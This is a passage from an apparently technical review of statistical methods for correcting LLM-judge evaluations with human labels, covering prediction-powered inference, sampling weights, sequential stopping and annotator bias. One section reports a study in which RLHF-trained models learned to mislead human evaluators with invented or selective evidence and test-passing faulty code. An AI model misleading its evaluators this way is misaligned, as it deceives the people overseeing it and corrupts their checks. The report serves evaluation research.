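The paper's theory covers the extreme case in which the user fixes both rates at single values. If the values are slightly wrong, the estimate has a bias that more data does not remove. Fixing the rates can still be better than estimating them in small samples, where the reduction in variance outweighs the bias, but it is worse in large ones. By the paper's formulas, fixing the rates would be worse for the chatbot team if the sensitivity were off by more than about 2 points, or the specificity by more than about 5, and few users know a judge's rates that accurately.

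In practice, the paper proposes calculating the ranges from the same human labels. Each range is a 75% credible interval, meaning it has a 75% probability of containing the error rate, given the labels and a flat prior. For the team's judge, the specificity would have to lie between about 0.73 and 0.85. These ranges add no outside knowledge and only stop the search from settling on error rates that fit the judge-only labels well but the human-labelled sample badly.

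The gains are correspondingly modest. On toxic comments and unsafe answers, the constraints reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, roughly the same as adding 10% more human labels. The reduction reached about 30% when the method also grouped items by the judge's confidence and estimated separate error rates for each group. The theory does not cover ranges learned from the same labels, so these experimental results have no theoretical guarantee.

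Feng and colleagues extended their certification test in a similar way, by adding bounds on the judge's error rates. The bounds raised the test's power, mostly with fewer than 50 human labels, but wrong bounds can raise the rate of false certification above the stated level. The tightest bounds they tried were within 1% to 5% of the judge's actual error rates, which a real user would not know.

### When the error rates carry over

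If the human labels are a random sample of the items being evaluated, tuned PPI is the better choice. The error-rate correction is useful when the labels come from somewhere else. Suppose the team has only the old 200 human labels to evaluate the better chatbot, which has a human acceptance rate of 95%. If its error rates stay the same, the judge accepts 91.25% of the new answers.

| Method, using the old human labels | Estimate |
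|---|---|
| Judge labels without correction | 0.913 |
| Plain PPI | 0.888 |
| Tuned PPI | 0.844 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.950 |

PPI now makes the estimate worse than no correction. The rectifier depends on the mix of good and bad answers, because the judge can overrate only bad answers and underrate only good ones. The judge overrated more answers than it underrated on the old chatbot, so its rate was 2.5 points too high. On the new chatbot, underrating is more common, and the judge's rate is 3.75 points too low. Tuned PPI does even worse because it starts from the old human average of 0.70. Rogan-Gladen corrects using only the judge's error rates within each class, which do not depend on the mix.

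Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations where the acceptance rate was 50% in the evaluated items and between 25% and 75% in the human-labelled set. Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased throughout, while PPI was biased whenever the two rates differed. Such differences are common because companies often label one set of answers and then reuse it for months. The team's interval for the new chatbot would be ±0.047, wider than the ±0.030 from 200 fresh human labels, but it would require no new labels.

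This correction assumes that the judge treats good and bad answers from the new chatbot exactly as it treated those from the old one. Lee and colleagues argue that this is reasonable when the judge and the prompt stay the same, but acknowledge that it can fail if the length or style of answers affects the judge. The assumption may well fail for a better chatbot, because its remaining mistakes are likely to be harder to spot.

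Some evidence suggests that a judge's error rates change with the systems being compared. In the Arena data of Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.2 as judge had a sensitivity of 0.82 and a specificity of 0.64 when comparing Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 0.64 and 0.50 when comparing Claude Opus 4 with Qwen3-235B. Each figure comes from only about 20 to 25 comparisons, so part of the difference could be chance.

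When the judge's error rates change, both methods give wrong estimates if they rely on old labels. Suppose half of the old chatbot's answers that humans rejected were long, and the judge wrongly accepted 40% of the long ones and none of the short ones, so its overall specificity was 0.80. A new chatbot has the same human acceptance rate as the old one, 0.70, but all of its rejected answers are long. The judge accepts 78.5% of the new chatbot's answers, which Rogan-Gladen corrects to 0.78 and plain PPI to 0.76.

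If the analyst knows which feature matters, such as answer length, Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the error rates separately for long and short answers, correcting each group, and combining the results. Every group then needs enough human labels of both classes. Having more than two possible labels also increases the need for human labels, because a scale with six grades has 30 separate error rates. In their simulation of such a scale, with 200 human labels and 1,000 items, 300 items belonged in the "weak reject" grade. The uncorrected judge put 322 there on average. The corrected estimate averaged 280 and varied more than three times as much from run to run.

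## How many human labels are needed, and how they must be chosen

A correction learned on one set of answers works on another only if the first set represents the second. The simplest way to ensure this is to draw the answers for human labeling at random from those under evaluation. Teams often use a convenient set instead, such as the first 200 answers of the month or the ones users complained about. Choosing answers that are hard for the judge can make the correction just as unreliable, even though it seems a better use of human time.

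### Labeling only the hard answers

Say the chatbot team's judge is unsure about 1,500 of the 10,000 answers, and its errors fall as follows:

| Answers | Number | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Average of F − Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge unsure | 1,500 | 345 | 180 | 0.11 |
| Judge sure | 8,500 | 255 | 170 | 0.01 |
| All | 10,000 | 600 | 350 | 0.025 |

If people label 200 of the unsure answers, the rectifier is about 0.11 and plain PPI gives 0.725 − 0.11 = 0.615. The human rate is 0.70, so the correction increases the error from 2.5 points to 8.5. Labeling more of the unsure answers would make the team more confident in 0.615 without reducing this error.

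The team can still favor hard answers if it also labels some easy ones and records the probabilities. If answer i has a probability πᵢ of getting a human label, the weighted rectifier is

rectifier = (1/N) × (sum of (Fᵢ − Yᵢ) / πᵢ over the labeled answers)

where N is the number of answers in the whole pool. Suppose the team labels a random 100 answers from each group. Each unsure answer then stands for 15 answers and each sure one for 85. In a typical sample, the judge wrongly accepts 23 of the unsure answers and wrongly rejects 12, while for the sure ones the counts are 3 and 2. The rectifier is

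(15 × 11 + 85 × 1) / 10,000 = 0.025

which is correct. Without the weights it would be 12/200 = 0.06.

The gain in precision is small here, with an interval of ±0.041 compared with ±0.043 from a simple random sample. The best split, 63 unsure and 137 sure answers, would give ±0.039. It includes so many sure answers because they make up most of the total, and a single disagreement among the 100 labeled here moves the estimate by 0.85 percentage points. If sure answers have no chance of being labeled, no weighting can correct the estimate.

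Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated how non-random labeling affects nine common significance tests corrected with PPI. The simulated groups did not differ, so each test should have found a difference in 5% of runs. With random labeling, the average rates were between 4.4% and 5.3%, and the worst scenario reached 12.5%. When labeling was non-random and the analysis ignored this, the average rates rose only to between 4.7% and 6.3%, but the worst scenario reached 59%. A team that cannot sample randomly may therefore still have an error rate near 5%, but it has no way of knowing whether it does.

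### Answers from the same conversation

The standard errors also assume independent answers. Answers from one conversation share a topic, a user and often a mistake, so the tenth adds less information than the first. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (answers per conversation − 1) × correlation

Here the correlation is between the judge's errors, F − Y, on two answers from the same conversation. If the team's 200 answers come from 20 conversations of ten answers each, and the correlation is 0.2, the design effect is 2.8. The 200 labels estimate the judge's average error only as precisely as 71 independent labels would. The PPI interval should be ±0.072, but a team that ignored the grouping by conversation would report ±0.043, which has coverage of about 76%.

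Taking one answer from each of 200 conversations avoids the problem. If the labels already exist, the analyst can calculate the judge's average error in each conversation and base the standard error on those 20 averages. In a bootstrap, including the one in AltRA-Test, the analyst should resample whole conversations.

Answers from the same system form clusters too. Human labels on answers from four chatbots can show how the judge treats those four, but for conclusions about chatbots in general, the sample size is only four. A paired test comparing chatbots requires human labels on every chatbot's answers to the same prompts.

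### Choosing the judge on separate labels

The team must settle on a judge and a prompt before looking at the human labels, and it is easy to break this rule by accident. Arawjo counts even informal changes as violations, such as rewording the prompt after reading through the disagreements.

The harm from tuning a judge on the same labels used to compute its rectifier depends on how closely the judge can fit individual answers. If a team tries ten prompts that each agree with people 90.5% of the time and make independent errors, the best of them on the team's 200 labels will show about 94% agreement. Its rectifier will be slightly too small, so plain PPI will overestimate the human rate by about 0.8 points, and coverage will fall from 95% to about 93%. But if the team pastes all 200 labeled answers into the prompt as examples, the judge can copy the labels, which makes the rectifier zero.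 If the judge does no better on new answers than before, PPI gives 0.725 ± 0.009, an interval that misses the human rate.

Choosing among prompts, such as the five tried in AltRA-Test, distorts replacement tests more, because their result depends directly on measured agreement. The remedy in every case is for the team to randomly set aside separate labels for tuning before anyone looks at the data.

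### When there are only a few dozen labels

Even with a random sample, the normal interval (the estimate ± 1.96 standard errors) can be misleading when the sample is small and one of the labels is rare. With 20 human labels, the interval covers the true acceptance rate about 95% of the time if that rate is 70%, but only 64% of the time if it is 95%. This is mainly because 36% of samples at the higher rate contain no rejected answer and give an interval of 1.00 ± 0.

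Arawjo simulated yes-or-no labels at 12 rates between 2% and 98%, with 2,000 repetitions for each rate and sample size. A second set of simulations drew small samples from real benchmark results and treated the full results as the truth. The table shows the average coverage of intervals meant to reach 95%.

| Labels | Normal, synthetic data | Wilson, synthetic data | Normal, benchmark data | Wilson, benchmark data |
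|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69% | 96% | 85% | 96% |
| 30 | 80% | 96% | 91% | 96% |
| 50 | 88% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| 80 | 90% | 96% | 94% | 96% |
| 100 | 91% | 95% | 95% | 96% |

The normal interval does worse on the synthetic data partly because seven of the 12 rates are at most 10% or at least 90%. The ordinary bootstrap is no more reliable, with 80% coverage at 30 labels.

The Wilson interval, which Arawjo recommends for yes-or-no labels, contains every rate compatible with the observed share. It uses the standard error that each candidate rate implies, so it has a sensible width even when all the labels agree. For 20 acceptances out of 20, it runs from 0.84 to 1. For graded scores, Arawjo recommends calculating a t-interval on the log-odds scale and converting it back, which keeps it within the range of possible scores. In simulations with scores from 1 to 5, its coverage was 95% to 96%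 at every sample size.

These figures are for averages of human labels alone, but PPI has a similar weakness because its interval depends on how often the judge and the humans disagree. The team's judge agrees with the humans on every answer in 5% of random samples of 30 and in 14% of samples of 20. PPI's interval is then calculated as if the judge made no errors. Arawjo's remedy, which resembles the imaginary counts of Lee and colleagues, is to add two made-up answers to the labeled set, one wrongly accepted and one wrongly rejected. With 30 real labels, this widens the team's interval from ±0.009 to about ±0.09.

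With 15 to 50 labels, the estimate of the best weight λ is also unreliable, and tuned PPI can be less precise than the human labels alone. Arawjo's software package, evalstats, therefore recalculates λ on 800 random resamples of the labeled items and records the share, τ, in which it is at least one half. The weight it uses is

λ = w × (estimated λ) + (1 − w) × τ, where w = n / (n + 20)

With 30 labels, w is 0.6. If the estimated λ is 0.77 and τ is 0.95, the package uses 0.84. It also widens the interval to account for uncertainty in λ. The random-labeling results above include both changes, which can slightly reduce power when the judge is very good.

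Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each system or condition, and evalstats gives no PPI results with fewer than 15. In one check on real data, six model judges scored 860 student essays on four topics. The judges' average scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the trained human raters' did not (p = 0.47). Arawjo then drew 30 human-labeled essays per topic at random, 300 times, and the corrected test found a difference in only 5% of the draws. Thirty labels can therefore be enough for a valid result, but the estimate would be imprecise, with an interval of about ±0.11 for the chatbot team.

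### Stopping early

Ordinary 95% intervals are unreliable if a team labels in batches and stops when the interval looks good enough. Each interval has a 5% chance of missing the human rate, so repeated checks raise the chance that at least one misses. If the team calculates an interval after every 20 labels, up to 200, that chance is about 19%, and the team might stop at an interval that misses. Stopping at a target width can also mislead, because the normal-approximation interval has zero width if the first 20 labels are all acceptances.

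A confidence sequence is a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the quantity being estimated, however often the team checks the results. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) constructs one from imaginary bets. For every candidate value of the human rate, a gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the candidate is wrong. If the candidate is correct, the bets are fair and the gambler's expected wealth stays at one dollar. The chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 dollars is then at most 1 in 20. At any moment, the interval spans all the candidates against which the gambler has less than 20 dollars.

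The method also randomly selects which items people label. Every item has the same chance of being labeled until at least 30 labels are available. After that, the chance is proportional to how unpredictable the human label is, given the item's features and the judges' scores, but never falls below a fixed minimum. The estimate weights each label by the inverse of the probability that its item was selected, as in the weighted rectifier.

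In the main simulation, three judges scored 10,000 items, with a budget of about 2,000 human labels. Over 500 runs, the confidence sequences had more than 95% coverage. They narrowed to ±0.05 after 620 labels on average, compared with 880 for PPI with uniform random audits and 734 for the best competing method. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, the method needed about 870 labels, compared with about 1,100 for its best competitor.

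Choosing which items to label accounted for only part of the saving. At a width of 0.06, it required about 10% fewer labels than uniform auditing. Choosing items on which the judges were unsure was no better than uniform auditing, and choosing items on which they disagreed with each other was clearly worse.

A confidence sequence lets a team stop labeling at any time, but it is wider than an ordinary interval. With the full budget, the confidence sequence was 0.054 wide, while an ordinary interval from the same method was 0.034 wide. Narrowing the confidence sequence to 0.034 would take about 2.5 times as many labels. A team that knows how many labels it can afford should fix the number in advance and calculate the interval once.

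Gao and colleagues also tested three kinds of bad judges. In one set of runs, all three judges scored items much too high. In another, the correlation between their errors rose from 0.16 to 0.82. In the third, they all misread the same 8% of items. Coverage held up in each case, and the method still needed the fewest labels. The method doesn't require accurate or independent judges, because the random audits reveal their errors. But all of these runs treat the human label as the truth, so they don't show what happens when humans misread those items too.

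### Choosing which models people compare

A leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena chooses which two models each voter sees, and it can use earlier votes to focus on new or closely matched models. Votes are still scarce, which leaves some rankings uncertain. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a mathematics leaderboard from October 2026 on which the top model's true rank could be anywhere from 1 to 29.

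Uneven sampling can change the ranking. Suppose model A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in 60% of votes. If every pair counts equally, the three models tie. The usual Bradley-Terry model cannot represent this cycle because it gives each model a single score and predicts votes from the differences between scores. A platform that mostly compares A with B will therefore rank A first, however many votes it collects.

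Sargent and colleagues fix the target by giving every pair equal weight. They divide each vote's contribution by the probability that the platform would choose that pair at that moment, so a vote on a pair with a 5% chance counts ten times as much as one on a pair with a 50% chance. They then add a judge's predictions for all pairs on a large set of extra prompts, and use the weighted votes to correct the judge's errors. Each pair has its own λ. In large samples, this estimator is at least as precise as the same estimator without the judge.

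With a better judge, the platform can do less random sampling and run more of the cheaper comparisons. Sargent and colleagues report saving up to 53% of evaluation costs in synthetic experiments, but they prove that some random sampling is still needed unless the judge is perfect. The guarantee also applies only at a time fixed in advance, so it no longer holds if the platform stops as soon as the comparison it prefers becomes significant.

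### A budget for plus or minus three points

The chatbot team wants to know the human acceptance rate to within ±0.03. With human labels alone, it needs

1.96² × 0.70 × 0.30 / 0.03² = 897

labeled answers. With tuned PPI, it needs enough labels for an effective sample size of 897, so it has to solve

n = 897 × (1 − r² / (1 + n/N))

where r² is again the squared judge-human correlation and N the number of judge-only labels.

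| Judge | r² | Judge-only labels | Human-labeled answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 897 |
| Weak judge | 0.20 | 10,000 | 730 |
| Moderate judge | 0.40 | 10,000 | 557 |
| The team's judge | 0.59 | 1,000 | 555 |
| The team's judge | 0.59 | 10,000 | 385 |

The team already has 200 labeled answers and needs 185 more. If three people label each answer, the total is 1,155 individual labels, compared with 2,691 without the judge. The 100 or so items that the replacement tests typically require would give a wider interval, about ±0.06.

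A team without labels doesn't know r², so Arawjo advises planning for a range of plausible values. Arawjo's rule of thumb is to aim for an r² of at least 0.4 and to give up on a judge below 0.2, because the gain at 0.2 was as low as 6% in the worst simulated setting. By the formula, a judge at 0.2 would still save this team 167 labels, which may be worthwhile if each label takes an expert several minutes.

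The budget of 385 labels assumes that answers are independent and that the team checks the result only once. If the team took ten answers from each conversation, and answers within a conversation had a correlation of 0.2, it would need about 1,080 labels. If it instead wanted to check after every label and stop at any time, the ratio from Gao and colleagues' simulations suggests it would need nearly 1,000.

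## How human labels err systematically, and whether judges share the errors

Random sampling and a large enough budget make the average human label precise, but they don't correct errors that most people share. Detecting these errors requires either items whose correct label is known or pairs of answers that differ only in the feature suspected of causing the errors. Studies of both kinds have found systematic errors, though some features often blamed for them don't sway people.

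### Tone, length and polish

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo warned in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) that an assertive tone leads people to approve flawed answers. Guiming Chen and colleagues compared the biases of people and models in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024).

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features using controlled pairs of answers. A language model rewrote answers to make them longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, people compared 100 pairs, with three votes per pair. They mostly did not favor the features. The correlation between human preference and the amount of the feature was slightly negative on average (−0.12), and people chose the flattering version only about half the time.

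Lists seem to be an exception. The study's reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences, favored the list in 89.5% of pairs and disagreed with the human majority in only about 15%, so the human majority must have favored the list in roughly three-quarters of pairs or more. A list can be easier to read, so this preference is reasonable if the question is which answer people like, but it is an error if the question is which answer is correct.

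The evidence on length bias is mixed. In the preference data examined in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the chosen responses were on average only about three words longer than the rejected ones. A preference for longer answers also isn't necessarily a bias. *JudgmentBench* (2026) points out that good legal answers cover edge cases and details, which may require more words.

Polish may matter more when people judge a whole piece of work than when they judge its parts. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants rating individual sentences agreed about equally with a human annotator and an AI. When asked which they preferred overall, 43.9% chose the AI and 23.4% chose the human. The paper attributes this preference to the AI's style and structure. But participants also rated the AI's corrections higher in six of seven studies,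 so they may have preferred it partly because its work was better.

### Answers trained to win approval

Systematic errors in human labels are much larger when the answers come from a model that has learned what people approve of. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that score well on a stand-in for human approval, usually a reward model. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people accept a model's wrong answers before and after the model had this training.

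The study used two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. In the second, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to check a program written by the model and could run their own tests. Evaluators were paid more for correct verdicts. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs, counting only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

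| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong outputs accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions | Predicted verdicts of earlier evaluators | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions | Predicted votes on Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while the models' correctness barely changed. On the reading questions, the evaluators became worse than chance at spotting wrong answers. Their effort did not drop. They used the full three minutes before and after the training, and the programmers spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after it. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

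The trained models had learned to support wrong answers with invented or selective evidence and more consistent arguments. Some of their faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

Adding annotators would not solve this. If each evaluator independently had a 65.1% chance of accepting any given wrong answer, a majority of three would accept 72% of the wrong answers. At the 41% rate from before the training, the majority would accept 37%.

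However, the evaluators' errors were correlated. On the programming task, different people's verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with whether the program worked. If people had erred independently on working and faulty programs, their verdicts would have had a correlation of about 0.49², or 0.24, so they must have erred on many of the same programs. A likely reason is that they checked in similar ways, writing an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoiding complex inputs.

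These were small models with seven billion parameters, and the evaluators worked under time pressure, so the rates may not carry over to current chatbots or more careful annotators. The chatbot team's example is moderate by comparison, because its annotators accept a quarter of the unacceptable answers, which is less than any rate in the table.

### When the form forces a choice

A careful annotator can still produce a misleading label if the form allows only one answer and several are defensible. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call such a rating task indeterminate. They distinguish a forced choice, where the annotator picks one option, from a response set, where the annotator marks every option that is reasonable. Their model of an item's forced-choice ratings has three parts:

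observed choices = F × E × θ

Here θ gives the share of people who hold each view about which options are reasonable. The matrix E describes lapses of attention, and F describes how people pick one option when they find several reasonable. Even if nobody makes a mistake, the analyst can't recover θ from the observed choices unless the form has an option for every possible view, such as "both are reasonable".

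Suppose everyone considers both "accept" and "reject" reasonable for a fifth of the chatbot's answers, but people reject 70% of them when forced to choose. Judge A also rates both labels reasonable for these answers, but picks "accept" 80% of the time when forced to choose. Judge B wrongly rates all of these answers clearly unacceptable, so it always picks "reject". If the choices are independent, judge A agrees with people on 38% of these answers and judge B on 70%. A validation study based on forced choices would therefore favor judge B, even though judge A's ratings match people's views of the answers.

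Guerdan and colleagues found in simulations that this effect often matters more than careless rating when researchers choose between judges. One rating per item on a form that covered every view was as useful as three on a form that didn't. Compared with response sets, forced choices also underestimated how often a property such as toxicity was present.

Guerdan and colleagues also tested five judges on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments that people rated for toxicity. The ratings combine "not toxic" and "hard to say", so they had to assume what share of the people who gave this rating would also have considered "toxic" reasonable. The usual agreement score picked Claude Sonnet 3.5, which was the best judge if the share was 20% or less. If the share was 30%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 made the same decision as people, to allow or suppress a comment, only 55% of the time, compared with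 84% for Mistral Small. The real share is unknown, so this result shows how much the rating form could matter, not how much it did. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), the published version, covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, and reports that forced-choice validation picked judges that performed up to 31% worse than those picked with response sets.

Readers often can't check for such problems because papers don't describe the form. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examines 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences that used people to evaluate long generated texts. It checks for 20 details, such as the instructions, the number of annotators and how the researchers resolved disagreements. Only about half included guidelines for annotators or justified the qualities they asked about, even though any information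 at all counted. Very few calculated beforehand how many labels they needed.

Without documentation, readers can't tell whether the labels are biased. Human evaluation is also becoming less common. Mei and colleagues used language models to classify papers on long-form generation, and by their count 66% used human evaluation in 2024 and 43% in 2025.

The annotation workflow can also introduce errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators reviewed labels that an AI had proposed. When they had to supply a correction for every label they marked as wrong, they made fewer corrections and left more of the AI's errors. Annotators with a favorable view of AI also missed more errors, while those with a negative view more often changed correct labels.

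### How human errors could reach the judge

If the AI that proposes the labels in such a workflow is later used as the judge, or is similar to the judge, the human labels will contain some of the judge's errors. The judge can also pick up human errors through its training or its prompt.

Reward models are trained on people's choices between answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 such comparisons from the data used to train their reward models. When only one of the two answers contained a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time; when only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The reward models' preference for lists in the controlled pairs was much stronger, and on jargon their choices differed from the human majority's more than half of the time.

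The natural and controlled pairs aren't directly comparable, but the pattern suggests that training can amplify a slight human preference. Retraining supports this explanation, since the models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% when Bharadwaj and colleagues added examples in which the answer with the exaggerated feature lost. Amplification may also give the judge an error that people don't make. People and models both favor lists, but a small imbalance in the data may have taught the models a preference for jargon that people don't show when they see the pairs side by side.

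A judge can also pick up human errors from its prompt, because teams often include a few answers that people have already labeled. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) varied how many of the four examples in a prompt showed an answer being accepted. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, decided whether generated answers to questions about videos matched the reference answers. It judged the same 200 answers per dataset each time, so any change in its verdicts came from the examples. Two people labeled every answer, and another language model settled their disagreements.

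| Accepting examples in the prompt | Judge accepts, NExT-QA | Judge accepts, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 of 4, first set | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| 2 of 4, second set | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Only the prompt with mostly accepting examples noticeably changed the judge's verdicts. With that prompt, the judge accepted 66 of the 87 NExT-QA answers that the human consensus rejected, compared with 33 to 40 under the other prompts. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge is already biased towards acceptance, and that rejecting examples have to overcome this bias first. This is consistent with Jain and colleagues' finding that their judges recognised valid outputs far better than invalid ones. It fits less well with the results for the balanced prompts in the table, under which the judge accepted answers about as often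 as people did.

The result comes from one small judge and a single set of mostly accepting examples, which also had a different mix of question types. The question mix could still explain the result, but similar effects with only one example in the prompt make that less likely.

Lenient annotators would make such a prompt more likely. People accept 70% of answers, so if the chatbot team draws four labeled answers at random, at least three will be acceptances 65% of the time. With correct labels, the acceptance rate would be 60% and the figure would be 48%. But Ahmad and colleagues varied the balance of the labels, not their correctness. A judge that becomes more lenient in general errs in the same direction as the annotators, though not necessarily on the same answers.

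### Where judges and people differ

Judges also have biases that people lack. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three general-purpose models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) as judges. The models chose the flattering answer in about 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%. Human labels can help correct this kind of error.

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, looked for such differences in ordinary answers. Their statistical model assumes that people and judges respond to the same underlying quality, but that a judge may also respond to other features:

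judge's score = β × human score + γ × feature

If γ is zero, the feature affects the judge's ratings as it affects people's. A positive γ means the feature raises the judge's ratings relative to people's, and a negative one means it lowers them. The method estimates γ for several features at once, using human ratings and the probabilities that the judge assigns to each possible rating.

Maia Polo and colleagues applied this to six judges, with 2,780 rated responses from BigGen Bench and 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. On Chatbot Arena, three features made a significant difference for every judge:

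| Feature | γ for GPT-4.1 | Range across the six judges |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.54 | −0.54 to −2.05 |
| Creativity and engagement | −0.32 | −0.32 to −1.27 |
| Bold text | 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.77 |

People rewarded length and creativity more than the judges did, and bold text less. GPT-4.1 was the closest to people on all three. The differences were not significant on technical questions, where the smaller sample made them harder to detect.

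The finding on length seems to conflict with the common complaint that models prefer wordy answers, and with the results of Bharadwaj and colleagues, whose reward models chose the padded version in 60.1% of pairs. This may be because the studies measured different things. Bharadwaj and colleagues added words while trying to keep the substance the same, whereas longer answers on Chatbot Arena may contain more information. People could then prefer longer answers for their information and still dislike padding. Maia Polo and colleagues did not alter any answers, so their figures are associations and can't be used to test this explanation.

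Their figures also can't show whether people or judges are wrong. A negative γ for length could mean that people overrate long answers or that judges underrate them. If people and judges overrate a feature equally, γ is zero and the shared error goes undetected.

### Do they err on the same items?

To measure shared errors, a researcher needs Y, F and Y* for the same items. The programming task of Wen and colleagues comes close. The automatic scorer they used for training accepted a program if it passed the two simplest tests. Its verdicts correlated more strongly with people's verdicts (0.59) than people's verdicts did with whether the program worked (0.49). If the scorer and people had erred independently given the truth, their correlation could not have exceeded 0.49, so they must have shared errors.

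Wen and colleagues built this scorer to imitate how people check programs, so some overlap was to be expected. The scorer also isn't a language model. The reading task provides indirect evidence about language models. In that task, training a model to score well on a reward model learned from Chatbot Arena votes also made it better at fooling evaluators who hadn't cast any of those votes, which suggests that the reward model and the evaluators shared some weaknesses.

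None of these studies reports how often a prompted judge accepts the same wrong answers as people. The chatbot team could find out by comparing the judge's acceptance rate on bad answers that fooled its annotators with its rate on bad answers they caught. If the errors were independent, the two rates would be the same. In the example they are 95% and 20%, but the 95% is an assumption. If experts checked all 200 human-labeled answers, they would find about 20 bad answers that fooled the annotators and 60 that didn't. The estimated difference would be 75 points, plus or minus about 14, so 200 answers would be enough to detect an overlap as large as the one in the example.

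## What the estimators guarantee when the human labels are biased

Prediction-powered inference and the error-rate correction both remove the judge's average error, but they measure that error against the human labels. If those labels are biased in one direction, the corrected estimate has the same bias.

### The annotators' error stays in the estimate

Let b be the average human error, E[Y − Y*]. Plain PPI is unbiased for E[Y], and tuned PPI and the Rogan-Gladen formula converge to it as the samples grow. All of them therefore end up at

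E[Y] = E[Y*] + b

and so does a plain average of the human labels. Labeling more answers, by hand or with the judge, reduces the random error around E[Y] but doesn't change b.

For accept-or-reject labels, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, split b into the two kinds of mistake that annotators can make. In slightly different notation,

b = a × (1 − θ*) − m × θ*

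where θ* is the true acceptance rate, a is the share of bad answers that people accept, and m is the share of good answers that they reject. In the running example, a is 0.25 and m is zero, so b is 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10 and every estimate heads for 0.70 instead of 0.60.

The two kinds of mistake can also cancel. Annotators who accepted 15% of the bad answers and rejected 10% of the good ones would mislabel 12% of this chatbot's answers, yet b would be zero. With these error rates, the mistakes cancel only when the true rate is 60%. The same annotators would report 82.5% for a chatbot with a true rate of 90%.

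The judge doesn't appear in the formula, so a better judge, or one that makes none of the annotators' mistakes, would still give a corrected estimate of 0.70.

The papers behind these methods explicitly use human labels as the standard. Angelopoulos and colleagues measure the judge's error on what they call a gold-standard dataset, Chen and colleagues define their target as the mean human outcome, and Lee and colleagues treat human evaluation as the ground truth. According to *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, PPI and design-based supervised learning make no assumptions about the model's errors but need high-quality labels. A team with three hurried annotators may not have such labels, but the software will still report a 95% interval.

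### Narrower intervals miss the truth more often

An interval built for E[Y] contains the true rate only when random error offsets the bias. The table shows how often this happens for the chatbot team, using the normal approximation.

| Method, with 200 human labels | Typical 95% interval | Contains 0.70 | Contains 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.70 ± 0.064 | 95% | 13% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.70 ± 0.054 | 95% | 5% |
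| Plain PPI | 0.70 ± 0.043 | 95% | 0.5% |
| Tuned PPI | 0.70 ± 0.041 | 95% | 0.3% |

The most precise method produces the interval least likely to contain the true rate, 0.60. Adding the judge labels slightly reduces the estimate's typical distance from 0.60, from 10.5 points with the human labels alone to 10.2 with plain PPI. But it also narrows the interval, so the interval understates the error more severely. With only 50 human labels and no judge, the interval would contain 0.60 about 66% of the time because it would be wider, at ±0.13.

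Coverage of the true rate depends on the size of b relative to the half-width of the interval. It is about 83% when b is half the half-width, 50% when the two are equal, and 2.5% when b is twice the half-width. A team that collects enough labels for ±0.03 will therefore miss the true rate half the time if its annotators are biased by three percentage points. Choi and colleagues warn that even small human error rates matter in large evaluations. A larger evaluation narrows the interval without reducing the bias.

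Errors that the judge shares with the annotators make this worse. Suppose the team's judge accepted only 20% of the bad answers that fool people, instead of 95%. It would disagree with the annotators more often, so the plain PPI interval would widen from ±0.043 to ±0.057 and would contain 0.60 about 7% of the time instead of 0.5%. The judge that shares the annotators' errors is more valuable by the usual measures, because it saves more human labels.

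In Chen and colleagues' Chatbot Arena data, bias in the uncorrected judge labels left 90% intervals with 0% coverage of the human win rate in three of the six combinations of judge and model pair. The researchers could detect this because they had a human vote for every comparison. A team whose human labels are biased has no better labels to check them against.

### What random noise does

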